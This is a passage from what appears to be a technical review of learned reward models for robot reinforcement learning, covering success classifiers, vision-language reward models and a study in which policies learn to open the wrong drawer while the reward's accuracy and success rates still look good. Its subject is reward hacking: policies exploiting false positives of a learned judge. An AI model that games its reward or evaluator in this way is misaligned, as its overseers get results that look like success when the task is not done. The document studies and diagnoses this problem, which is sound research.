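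| IKEA side panel 2 | 2 side | 97% | 1.75 h | 79% | 100% |
| IKEA top panel | 3 side | 95% | 1 h | 35% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | 2 wrist, 1 side | 98% | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Object handover | 1 side | 99% | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% |
| Timing belt | 2 side | 96% | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Jenga whipping | none (human labels) | – | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 wrist | 97% | 1 h | 46% | 100% |

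For the first ten tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, which also learns from human takeovers but copies them instead of using a reward. It had the same number of training episodes and roughly as many takeovers per episode. Takeovers are impractical for the last two tasks, so the baselines for those copied 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

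HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6 for imitation. This follows from discounting, which makes earlier success worth more in HIL-SERL's training, whereas imitation training does not reward speed. On memory insertion, the imitation policy takes 8.3 seconds, or 83 steps, so its success is worth $0.97^{83} \approx 0.08$ at the start of the attempt. HIL-SERL's policy takes 4.8 seconds, so its success is worth 0.23.

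By the same calculation that Gao and colleagues used for 20 trials, 100 successes in 100 trials put the finished policy's true success rate above about 96%. Luo and colleagues don't report repeating the training, so we can't tell from these trials how often it would produce an equally good policy.

The paper also doesn't say whether a person or the classifier judged these trials. It defines success in physical terms, such as a memory stick fully inserted in its slot. The main text says that the evaluation protocol is in the supplement, but the 2024 supplement doesn't contain one. If the classifier judged the trials, any false positives would count as successes in the final results too.

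Other results make it unlikely that many of the successes were false. The computer booted after the robot did all four motherboard tasks in sequence. The three IKEA policies assembled the whole shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, with up to two attempts allowed per step, while policies trained by imitation succeeded once. A badly seated side panel would probably have kept the top panel from fitting.

### Why a frozen classifier was good enough

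The classifiers in HIL-SERL processed more frames than the mug experiment's classifier, with 32,000 steps for memory insertion compared with 6,200 for the mug. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report no exploitation. They don't investigate why, so the explanations below are mostly inference.

The most plausible explanation is that demonstrations and corrections keep the policy near states that resemble the classifier's training frames, since people produce all three by steering the robot through the task. For memory insertion, Luo and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions over the course of training. The positions increasingly formed a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections, narrowing toward the slot. The researchers use this to explain why the policy is reliable, but they didn't check how the classifier behaved inside or outside the funnel.

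HIL-SERL also tested how well the policy learns with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time on memory insertion, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on flipping. Human help therefore matters for learning most of these tasks, but the results reveal little about whether the policy exploits the classifier's errors. A success rate of 0% could mean that the policy never found any reward or that it was rewarded for false positives. Comparing the classifier's rewards with the real outcomes in the failed runs would distinguish the two.

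The form of the reward probably helps too. With a logarithmic reward, a false positive can score higher than any real success, whereas here both earn 1. But discounting still makes the earlier one worth more. A false positive reached in 20 steps would be worth $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$, more than twice as much as a real insertion after 48 steps. The robot could therefore still learn to exploit the classifier if it came across a quick false positive.

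Crops and wrist cameras may make such false positives rarer. A crop removes irrelevant parts of the scene. A wrist camera always shows the gripper from the same angle, and the arm can't swing into its view as it can with a camera on a stand. Luo and colleagues chose crops to focus on the area of interest and wrist cameras to help the policy work in new positions, but they didn't test how either affected the classifier. Wrist cameras can't be the whole explanation, because six of the eleven classifiers used only side cameras.

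The scenes also changed very little. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't randomize the tasks extensively or test them in unstructured environments. For memory insertion, the starting position varied by 4 cm in each horizontal direction, and for the handover the supplement lists no randomization. A classifier trained on 200 success frames therefore only had to work at the workbench where those frames were collected.

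Finally, a person watching the training could take over when the arm drifted into odd behaviour, before the policy got good at it. They could also stop and collect more examples if they saw the classifier reward a failure. But after a takeover, any frame the classifier has already rewarded stays in the buffer with a reward of 1 unless someone removes or relabels it, and the paper describes no step for doing that. Human takeover therefore protects mainly against behaviour that looks wrong before the classifier rewards it. It would do less against a memory stick that stops a millimetre short of its seat, which the person may not notice either.

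### The same recipe in another laboratory

*PAKT*, by two NVIDIA researchers, includes what is effectively an outside test of HIL-SERL. It keeps HIL-SERL's learning algorithm and overall approach but changes how the arm moves and how people guide it. Instead of using a SpaceMouse, the operator pushes the arm by hand, and software limits the arm's speed and acceleration to what the policy could produce itself.

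The classifiers again use a ResNet-10 with frozen pretrained layers, and their only input is wrist-camera images. The threshold of 0.85 should produce fewer false positives but more false negatives than a threshold of 0.5. The paper says the deliberately collected near misses made the reward considerably more reliable, but it doesn't compare classifiers trained with and without them.

The experiments compare HIL-SERL with the full system and with a hybrid that has the new controller but keeps the SpaceMouse. Each success rate comes from 100 trials per trained policy. The memory figures are averages over five training runs, and the other figures come from a single run. The intervention count is the sum of the intervention rate over all training steps.

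| Task | Success: HIL-SERL / hybrid / PAKT | Interventions: HIL-SERL / hybrid / PAKT |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 100% / 100% / 100% | 6,276 / 2,690 / 980 |
| Memory insertion | 88% / 99% / 98% | 8,780 / 5,205 / 3,325 |
| Fixture for a server tray | 99% / 98% / 99% | 5,937 / 2,026 / 1,342 |
| Power bar for the same tray | 85% / 98% / 99% | 9,286 / 2,920 / 1,327 |

HIL-SERL averaged 88% on memory insertion here, compared with 100% in the original paper. Some of the hardware and settings differed, so this doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests that the perfect scores depend on details of the setup. The reward probably didn't cause the lower score, because a better controller raised the average to 99% with the same kind of classifier.

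Pushing the arm by hand mainly reduced the need for interventions. The operator kept both hands above the robot and out of view of the wrist cameras, so the demonstration images didn't show a person. Having a person in the images had likely been a problem in guided cost learning. The same trained operator did all the demonstrations and interventions and knew which method was running, so the reduction may differ for other people.

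### Who gets credit after a takeover

When a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the policy's earlier actions. HIL-SERL addresses this by warning operators about long interventions. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode*, build a solution into the training procedure. They fine-tune π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

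Each attempt gets a single label, success or failure. If nobody intervenes, the label applies to the whole attempt. Otherwise it applies only to what the policy does after the person's last intervention. The policy's earlier steps get no label, because they led to a state where the person had to intervene. The person's steps get no label either, but the policy can still learn from them by imitation.

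From these labels, the program learns two quantities for every state $s$. One is the probability $p(s)$ that the policy will eventually succeed. The other, $V_e(s)$, is minus the expected number of steps until success, which the program learns only from successful data. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, it computes

$$A_v = \operatorname{logit} p(s') - \operatorname{logit} p(s), \qquad A_e = -1 + V_e(s') - V_e(s),$$

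where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The move then gets the weight

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big[(1-p(s))\,A_v + p(s)\,A_e\big],$$

which lies between 0 and 2 and determines how strongly the policy imitates that move.

Suppose a successful grasp raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6 and reduces the expected remaining steps from 200 to 198. Then $A_v \approx 1.25$, $A_e = 1$ and the weight is about 1.83. If the robot later hesitates at a success probability of 0.95 and neither estimate changes, then $A_v = 0$, $A_e = -1$ and the weight is 0.26. The formula mostly rewards raising the probability of success when success is uncertain, and mostly rewards speed once success is nearly assured. Autonomous attempts that fail get a weight of 0, so the policy never imitates them.

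Fang and colleagues tested the method with a two-armed robot on three tasks with soft objects: putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it shut, opening a paper bag and putting a bottle inside, and packing three items into a drawstring bag. After training on 200 demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of 50 trials. Initial training with the new method, in three rounds of 100 attempts each, raised these rates to 60%, 78% and 22%. Using only imitation on an equal mix of demonstrations and human interventions made the policy worse than before on the first and third tasks. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the large share of states in which a person had to intervene.

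Further rounds brought the best policies to 92%, 88% and 38%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of several policies, each tested in 50 trials, favors those that got lucky in testing. It also isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the rule for assigning credit, because the versions that use it also weight the moves differently from the baselines.

The paper doesn't state who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded. A false success would harm training here too, because the policy would imitate its own steps from the failed attempt. The estimate of $p$ would also rise in the states visited during that attempt, so the weights couldn't be relied on to correct the error.

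### Classifier or human label

Luo and colleagues used a classifier for every task except Jenga whipping, in which the robot uses a whip to knock a single block out of a tower. For that task, a person labelled each attempt when it ended. They don't explain why, but a frame taken just after the strike might show a tower that is still standing but about to fall. Each attempt lasted 20 steps and the run had 10,000 steps, so the person entered about 500 labels in an hour and a quarter, or one every nine seconds.

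A similar number would have been enough for memory insertion, where 32,000 steps at no more than 100 per attempt make at least 320 attempts. HIL-SERL needs a person beside the robot anyway, so labelling each attempt by hand would have added little work. But the classifier can also detect success at the step where it happens, which a person who judges only the end of an attempt doesn't do.

Among later users of the recipe, PAKT kept the classifiers for all four tasks, while the USER system can be used with or without them. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library with its own version of HIL-SERL, lists training the classifier as optional. The *Reward Model Guide* for RLinf, another training framework, describes a ResNet classifier alongside reward models that also process language.

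People who keep the classifier still have to define success, and their definition may be looser than the task itself. In memory insertion, Luo and colleagues counted a fully inserted stick as a success even though its locking clips were still open, which let the robot pull it out again for the next attempt. They note that an extra push after the policy has finished can lock the stick in place. The instructions for *wsrl robot*, which reuse the recipe for peg insertion, count a peg that is at least halfway in as a success, and many near-insertions as failures. A policy that pushes the peg halfway in and stops therefore earns the full reward without exploiting any error in the classifier.

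## General-purpose reward models trained on robot video

A HIL-SERL classifier covers only one task at one workbench, so each new task needs a new classifier. A general-purpose reward model can score many tasks from written instructions, so the person training the robot doesn't have to label anything. But they rely on a model that other people trained on other robots, and they need to check whether it scores their own robot's mistakes correctly.

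Researchers can test a general-purpose reward model either by comparing its scores with correct ones on stored video or by training a robot on its scores and counting how often the robot succeeds. As with success classifiers, good results on stored video don't guarantee good results on the robot.

### How RoboReward gets its failures

RoboReward gives each episode one score from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose this format after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained one reward model to predict success or failure, one to predict progress on a continuous scale and one to predict progress on a five-level scale, then fine-tuned policies with each. Both progress models worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure model did clearly worse. They preferred the five-level scale to the continuous one because people can label it more consistently.

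The score depends only on the final state. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress that still violates a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 means that the result misses one minor requirement, and a 5 means complete success.

The training data come from two sources. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and gave each episode a score of 5, because all of them are demonstrations. The other source, RoboArena, contains recordings of robot policies tested on Franka arms in many scenes. It includes natural failures, and the testers scored each attempt from 0 to 100, which converts easily to the five-step scale. But RoboArena supplies only 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, all from one type of robot.

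Lee and colleagues made the other failures from successful recordings. In counterfactual relabelling, the video stays the same and the instruction changes:

1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's movements and the final state.
2. It plans new instructions that the same video would fulfil to different degrees, using only objects that are visible.
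3. A small language model writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions against the scoring rules, and the program generates a new set if they are inconsistent.

For example, a video may show a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove. The video gets partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot moved the pepper, and a score of 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot.

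The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off at an early, middle or late point. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too. This pipeline is too slow to score a robot during training, so Lee and colleagues used its output to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba.

### Why successful recordings are not enough

Without the synthetic failures, every Open X-Embodiment video would have the label 5. The training loss for such a video is $-\log p(5 \mid \text{video}, \text{instruction})$, and the model can minimize it by always predicting 5, regardless of the object, the outcome or the instruction. The natural failures in RoboArena may not prevent this, because the model can learn to give low scores only to videos that look like RoboArena's.

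Lee and colleagues tested this by training the 4-billion-parameter model on less data. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
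| The same, plus shortened videos (RoboReward 4B) | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Adding many successes without matching failures made the model worse than the original Qwen3-VL, which had no reward training. Relabelled videos undid most of the damage, but the model became better than the original only with shortened videos.

Training on synthetic failures made almost no difference in the RoboArena column, which covers the benchmark's natural failures. The benchmark's other failures come from the same relabelling and shortening methods as the training data, so the improvement on them may partly reflect practice with synthetic failures. The experiment doesn't show whether RoboReward also got better at recognizing natural failures on other robots.

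### RoboReward's accuracy on stored episodes

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A person checked every score, and Lee and colleagues discarded those the checker rejected. They compared 22 models on the benchmark. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. RoboReward 4B came fourth with 0.845. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906.

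GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability, since it helped create and check the scores. The human checkers also saw its written reasoning, which may have influenced them. It even beat the larger GPT-5, which had an error of 0.811. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini was only fifth, behind two Qwen models with no reward training.

RoboReward 8B was also the best model on RoboArena, but its reward training helped less there. Training lowered the original Qwen model's error from 0.847 to 0.768 on RoboArena, and from 0.892 to 0.665 on the whole benchmark. The overall figure weights its 23 subsets equally, so RoboArena hardly affects it despite supplying over a third of the episodes. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.39 on a two-armed towel task.

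The mean absolute error also doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, or one large error from several small ones that add up to the same amount. Suppose ten failed episodes all deserve a 1. A model that gives one of them a 5 and scores the rest correctly has an error of 0.4, and so does a model that gives four of them a 2. The first model is much more dangerous for training, because it gives a failure the same reward as a complete success.

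Even so, when Lee and colleagues trained policies in the simulated tasks on reward models of varying accuracy, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the policy's final performance.

### Training a WidowX arm with RoboReward

For the real-robot test, Lee and colleagues used a six-joint WidowX arm and a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They fine-tuned it with DSRL, an algorithm that learns which starting noise leads to good actions and leaves the pretrained policy unchanged.

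The robot's tasks were to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel and to pull open a drawer. Neither RoboReward nor Gemini received further training for these tasks. Each training run had 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, and the reward came only at the end of an episode. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
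| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks, but how much worse it did than human rewards is less clear. On the monkey task, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded 10 times and the one trained with human rewards succeeded 15 times. Two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in five. On the drawer task, the counts were closer, at 16 and 18. The human labels were also only 1 or 0, while RoboReward could reward partial progress, so a person who scored from 1 to 5 might have trained a better policy still.

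Lee and colleagues also give three examples of Gemini's errors, but none of RoboReward's. In all three, Gemini identified the objects correctly but got the outcome wrong. In one, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave a 5. The description they requested from it had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In another, the drawer opened but Gemini gave a 2, and its description ended before the grasp. In the third, it gave a 5 when the monkey was still hanging above the towel.

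### Learning from comparisons

RoboReward scores an episode once, at the end. *Robometer* introduced a model that scores every frame, which lets it reward progress during an episode.

In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the easy way to label progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$, but this has the same weakness as giving every video a 5. The model can predict the label fairly well by estimating how long the robot has been moving, without detecting whether the movement achieves anything. The label also doesn't work for failures. If the robot lifts a marker and drops it, progress rises and then falls, so somebody would have to label each frame by hand.

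Comparisons avoid this problem because a failed attempt needs no progress score and only has to be ranked below a successful attempt at the same task. The model receives an instruction and two videos, and it outputs the probability $q$ that the first video fulfils the instruction better. The loss is $-\log q$ if the first video is better and $-\log(1-q)$ if the second is. For example, if $q = 0.8$, the loss is 0.22 when the first is better and 1.61 when the second is.

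The researchers built the pairs in three ways:

- **Different outcomes:** both videos have the same instruction, but one shows a success and the other a failure, or one gets further than the other.
- **Different tasks:** only one of the videos matches the instruction. The other gets a progress label of 0 throughout, however well the robot does its own task. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the model can't simply recognize the matching video by its surroundings.
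- **Rewound video:** one video shows a demonstration running forward, and the other shows it partly or wholly in reverse. The progress labels fall as the video runs backward.

The training data consist of just over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. About 140,000 of the recordings come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

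Like RoboReward 4B, the Robometer model is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. It has three outputs, and training minimizes the sum of their losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The first term is the comparison loss, the second is for progress at each frame, and the third is for a separate success output, which should be 1 once the task is complete and 0 before. Many demonstrators left the recording running after they had finished, so the researchers spent about two minutes per dataset watching ten recordings and setting a typical end point.

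During robot training, the model receives a single video, and only its progress and success outputs are used. The comparisons still help because all three outputs share the same network, so what it learns about distinguishing good attempts from bad ones can also improve the progress score.

### Robometer's accuracy on stored episodes

The main test used recordings from three universities that none of the compared models had trained on. (The paper gives the number of recordings as 976 in one place and 571 in another.) The researchers trained versions of Robometer with and without comparisons and failed recordings, and measured how closely predicted progress followed time in successful videos. They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the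 same task. They also measured the average gap in final score between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's $\tau$ | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, without failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

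The model trained only on progress labels tracked progress in successful videos almost perfectly, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.08 on average. A test using only successful videos would not have revealed this. Training on comparisons helped even without failed recordings, and adding failures helped further. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.31 means the model orders about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%.

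On the same test, RoboReward 4B had a $\tau$ of 0.50 and RoboReward 8B had 0.47. Robometer's method also did better than both when trained on RoboReward's data, with 0.55. RoboReward may be at some disadvantage here because it gives only five different scores, so many pairs tie, and ties count as neither right nor wrong. The 8B model did slightly worse than the 4B model on this test but clearly better on the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, so a single accuracy figure isn't a reliable guide to which model to use.

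### Ending an episode automatically

Robometer can also decide when an attempt is over. According to Luo and colleagues, in *CriticHack*, the published recipe for online training gives the reward

$$r_t = \hat p_t - c$$

at each step, where $\hat p_t$ is the predicted progress and $c$ is a fixed cost. The episode ends once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6.

Subtracting $c$ from the reward at each step gives the robot a reason to finish. With $c = 1$ and no discounting, a robot that hovers at a progress of 0.9 for 50 steps collects −5, while one that finishes after 10 such steps collects −1. Without the subtraction, the totals would be 45 and 9, so the robot would learn to hover just short of success.

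However, the recipe also relies heavily on the success output being accurate. Each further step reduces the robot's total reward, so the robot benefits from ending the episode whether or not it has done the task. If the success output wrongly exceeds 0.6, the episode ends before the robot can correct its mistake. On a drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that the output exceeded this threshold in 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 73% of successful attempts.

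### Training a Franka arm with Robometer

The main robot experiment in *Robometer* again used DSRL, this time with a Franka arm and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The researchers compared Robometer with RoboReward 4B, using each model both to reward the robot and to detect success. A person only had to reset the scene between attempts.

On a single-stage task, π0 succeeded in 20% of 20 trials before training. After 10,000 steps (at most 45 minutes), the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% and the one trained with RoboReward in 55%. On a two-stage task, where the reward model also decided when to start the second stage, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

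The researchers attribute RoboReward's weaker results mainly to the fact that it often gave the maximum score when the robot handled the wrong object. The program then counted the attempt as a success and ended it early, and training made the robot more likely to repeat the mistake. In the two-stage task, unreliable scores also moved the robot on to the next stage at the wrong time.

This is a little surprising, because relabelling should have taught RoboReward to give a score of 1 when the robot handles the wrong object. One possible reason is that many relabelled instructions describe something quite unlike the video, so a model can learn to reject them without learning to tell one bowl from another.

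This kind of error may also be especially important with DSRL. DSRL can only choose among movements the pretrained policy already produces, so the robot is unlikely to discover an unusual trick such as holding its arm in front of the camera. But a pretrained policy sometimes picks up the wrong object, and DSRL can make it do so more often.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to RoboReward. Lee and colleagues built it to score complete episodes, but here it also had to detect success while the robot was still moving. They had also used the 8-billion-parameter version for their own robot experiment. With 20 trials per policy, the gap between 70% and 20% is convincing, but the gap between 85% and 55% could more easily be luck. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on human labels, so it doesn't show how much Robometer's errors lowered the success rate.

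Robometer also did better when the robot learned only from stored data. The researchers tested this with a mix of good and poor demonstrations on two tasks, using an SO-101, a small low-cost arm that wasn't in Robometer's training data. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative on each task. RoboReward did about as well as a sparse reward, partly because it often gave poor demonstrations high scores.

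### A reward without reward training

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid the problem of collecting failures by not training a reward model at all. They show an ordinary vision-language model the video so far, together with a statement that it shows a robot completing the instructed task. They then ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

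$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{ instruction}).$$

Earlier methods prompted the model to output task progress as a percentage. Chen and colleagues argue that open models often interpret a video reasonably well but are bad at expressing progress as a number. Reading the probability directly from the model avoids having to generate a number.

On 150 successful episodes, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The model therefore distinguishes the instructions well, but it gives "True" a fairly low probability even when the task is done, so its output can't be used directly as the probability of success.

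Chen and colleagues tested success detection on 150 successful and 129 failed episodes from small LeRobot arms. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. TOPReward reached 0.939 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.965 with the 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. The difference between 0.939 and 0.930 is too small to mean much with 279 episodes. These TOPReward scores also combine the answers to several differently worded prompts, so they don't measure the simple formula above on its own.

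Robometer reports a very different result for TOPReward. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, TOPReward's Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.13, against 0.64 for Robometer. The two evaluations used different episodes and measures, and possibly different prompts. Chen and colleagues warn that TOPReward can do much worse if the prompt follows the usual chat format. Each group found its own method better, so an independent comparison would be useful.

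The robot experiment in *TOPReward* didn't involve trial and error. Chen and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks with an SO-100 arm and trained a policy to copy them. They used the reward only to decide how strongly the policy should copy each part of a demonstration, with the weight

$$\Delta_t = \min\big(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\; 2\big),$$

where $t-1$ is the previous point at which they computed the reward. If the reward rises by 2 between two points, the weight is about 1.49, and if it falls by 2, the weight is about 0.67. The table gives the results of ten trials per task, with partial credit for completing part of a task.

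| Task | Ordinary copying | Copying with TOPReward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car in box | 2 | 3 |
| Red cube on green cube | 1 | 2.33 |
| Pen in cup | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Doll in box | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up cube | 7 | 10 |
| Cube in cup | 6 | 9 |

The weights helped on all six tasks, with gains of between 0.66 and 3 points out of 10. No single gain is large enough to be strong evidence, but if the weights made no difference, all six tasks would improve only about one time in 64. The weights therefore probably help the robot learn from imperfect demonstrations.

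The experiment provides much less evidence about whether TOPReward is safe to use for reinforcement learning. The policy only imitated human demonstrations, and an error in the reward could at most double the weight of a demonstrated movement. A policy that learns by trial and error could find new behaviour that makes the model answer "True" even when the task is not done.

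## A policy that succeeds more often and also acts on the wrong object more often

In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo and colleagues show that a reward can pass both of the usual checks, accuracy on stored video and a rising success rate during training, while the policy increasingly does the task with the wrong object. (They are not the Luo and colleagues who developed HIL-SERL.)

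### Three outcomes for a drawer

The main task is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. The upper drawer is already partly open, so the robot can easily pull it instead. After each attempt, a program reads the drawer positions from the simulator and assigns one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the middle drawer does not get that far, and the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it started.
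- **Other failure:** any other unsuccessful attempt. Most of these make little progress.

The reward models receive only camera images and the instruction, so the simulator's verdict is an independent success measure.

The robot starts with a diffusion policy trained by imitation, without a learned reward. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 252 million parameters of the policy's denoising network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions from high-scoring attempts more likely but limits the size of each update. A training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 attempts. The reward model stayed frozen and scored each attempt once, at the end. Robometer's score was its success probability at the last of eight video frames.

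In control runs, the reward was the true completion, which is how far the middle drawer ended up open divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. The starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts were the same, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the reward.

### Both rates rise together

The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on the same 512 starting conditions before and after training.

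| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, success rose from 17.2% to about 27%, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14.1% to 25%. Training on the true completion raised success at least as much and hardly changed wrong-object failures.

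All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures more than any of the five completion runs did. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate them this cleanly, so the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.008. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward on a second machine, and the groups still did not overlap.

The extra successes with Robometer also involved the wrong drawer more often. Over all eight runs, in about half of them the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further open, compared with about a quarter with the true completion.

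With the published recipe, the cost per step stops once Robometer detects success. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this happened at step 236 on average when the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only at step 295 of 300 for real successes. The wrong drawer therefore saved the robot about 60 steps of cost. (In these training runs, the simulated attempts always lasted the full 300 steps, and the early ending only affected how the program added up the reward.)

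Luo and colleagues also tested a second starting policy with a different cabinet layout. This policy had already trained on both reward models, and its wrong-object failures rose by another 3.8 points with Robometer. They compared each attempt before training with the attempt from the same starting conditions after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-drawer failures replaced other failures, so they did little harm to the success rate.

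### The finished policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues ran the hardware test with a Franka Research 3 arm and a full-scale real cabinet that matched the simulated one. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and used the robot only for evaluation.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
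| After training on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. For the trained policies, these were 40 trials for each of three training runs per reward. The experimenters alternated between the conditions in random order. Before the first trial, they chose the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards as the main comparison. That difference was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

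On the robot, the evidence that Robometer training made the policy succeed more often is weaker than the evidence that it made the policy open the wrong drawer more often. Measured success rose by 6.7 points, but the interval extends about 9 points either way and so includes zero.

The test shows that a habit learned in simulation can carry over to a real arm. It does not show that training on real camera images would produce the same habit, though there is some indirect evidence that it would. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score videos of the starting policy on the robot, the scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures. These averages are rough, since the 120 trials included only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

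### How an accurate reward model hides the error

The first check usually produces an AUROC, which Chen and colleagues also used for TOPReward. On the starting policy's 512 simulated attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which most people would consider good. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures alone was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

The overall figure is a weighted average. If $S$ stands for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures and $N$ for other failures, then

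$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|W|}{|W|+|N|}.$$

The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. The AUROC against other failures was 0.914, which gives

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, wrong-object failures usually did score higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

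Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to test whether Robometer distinguishes the drawers at all. The table gives the average scores for 3,584 attempts from the starting policy and the policies trained from it.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
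| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores fall almost to zero when the instruction is about a cup, so it does respond to the kind of task. But an instruction to open the top drawer raises the score for opening the middle one. RoboReward 8B has the same weakness. When the instruction named the top drawer, it gave attempts that opened the middle drawer an average of 4.91 out of 5, and those that opened the top drawer 4.83.

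This is surprising because, in *Robometer*, the model compared pairs of videos showing different tasks and picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But such pairs, like many of RoboReward's relabelled instructions, rarely require a model to tell similar objects apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

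### Which outcomes become more frequent

The second check also fails to detect the problem, because training can make both successes and wrong-object failures more frequent.

Suppose that the starting policy makes each possible attempt $\tau$ with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$, and that training can change these probabilities freely. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy:

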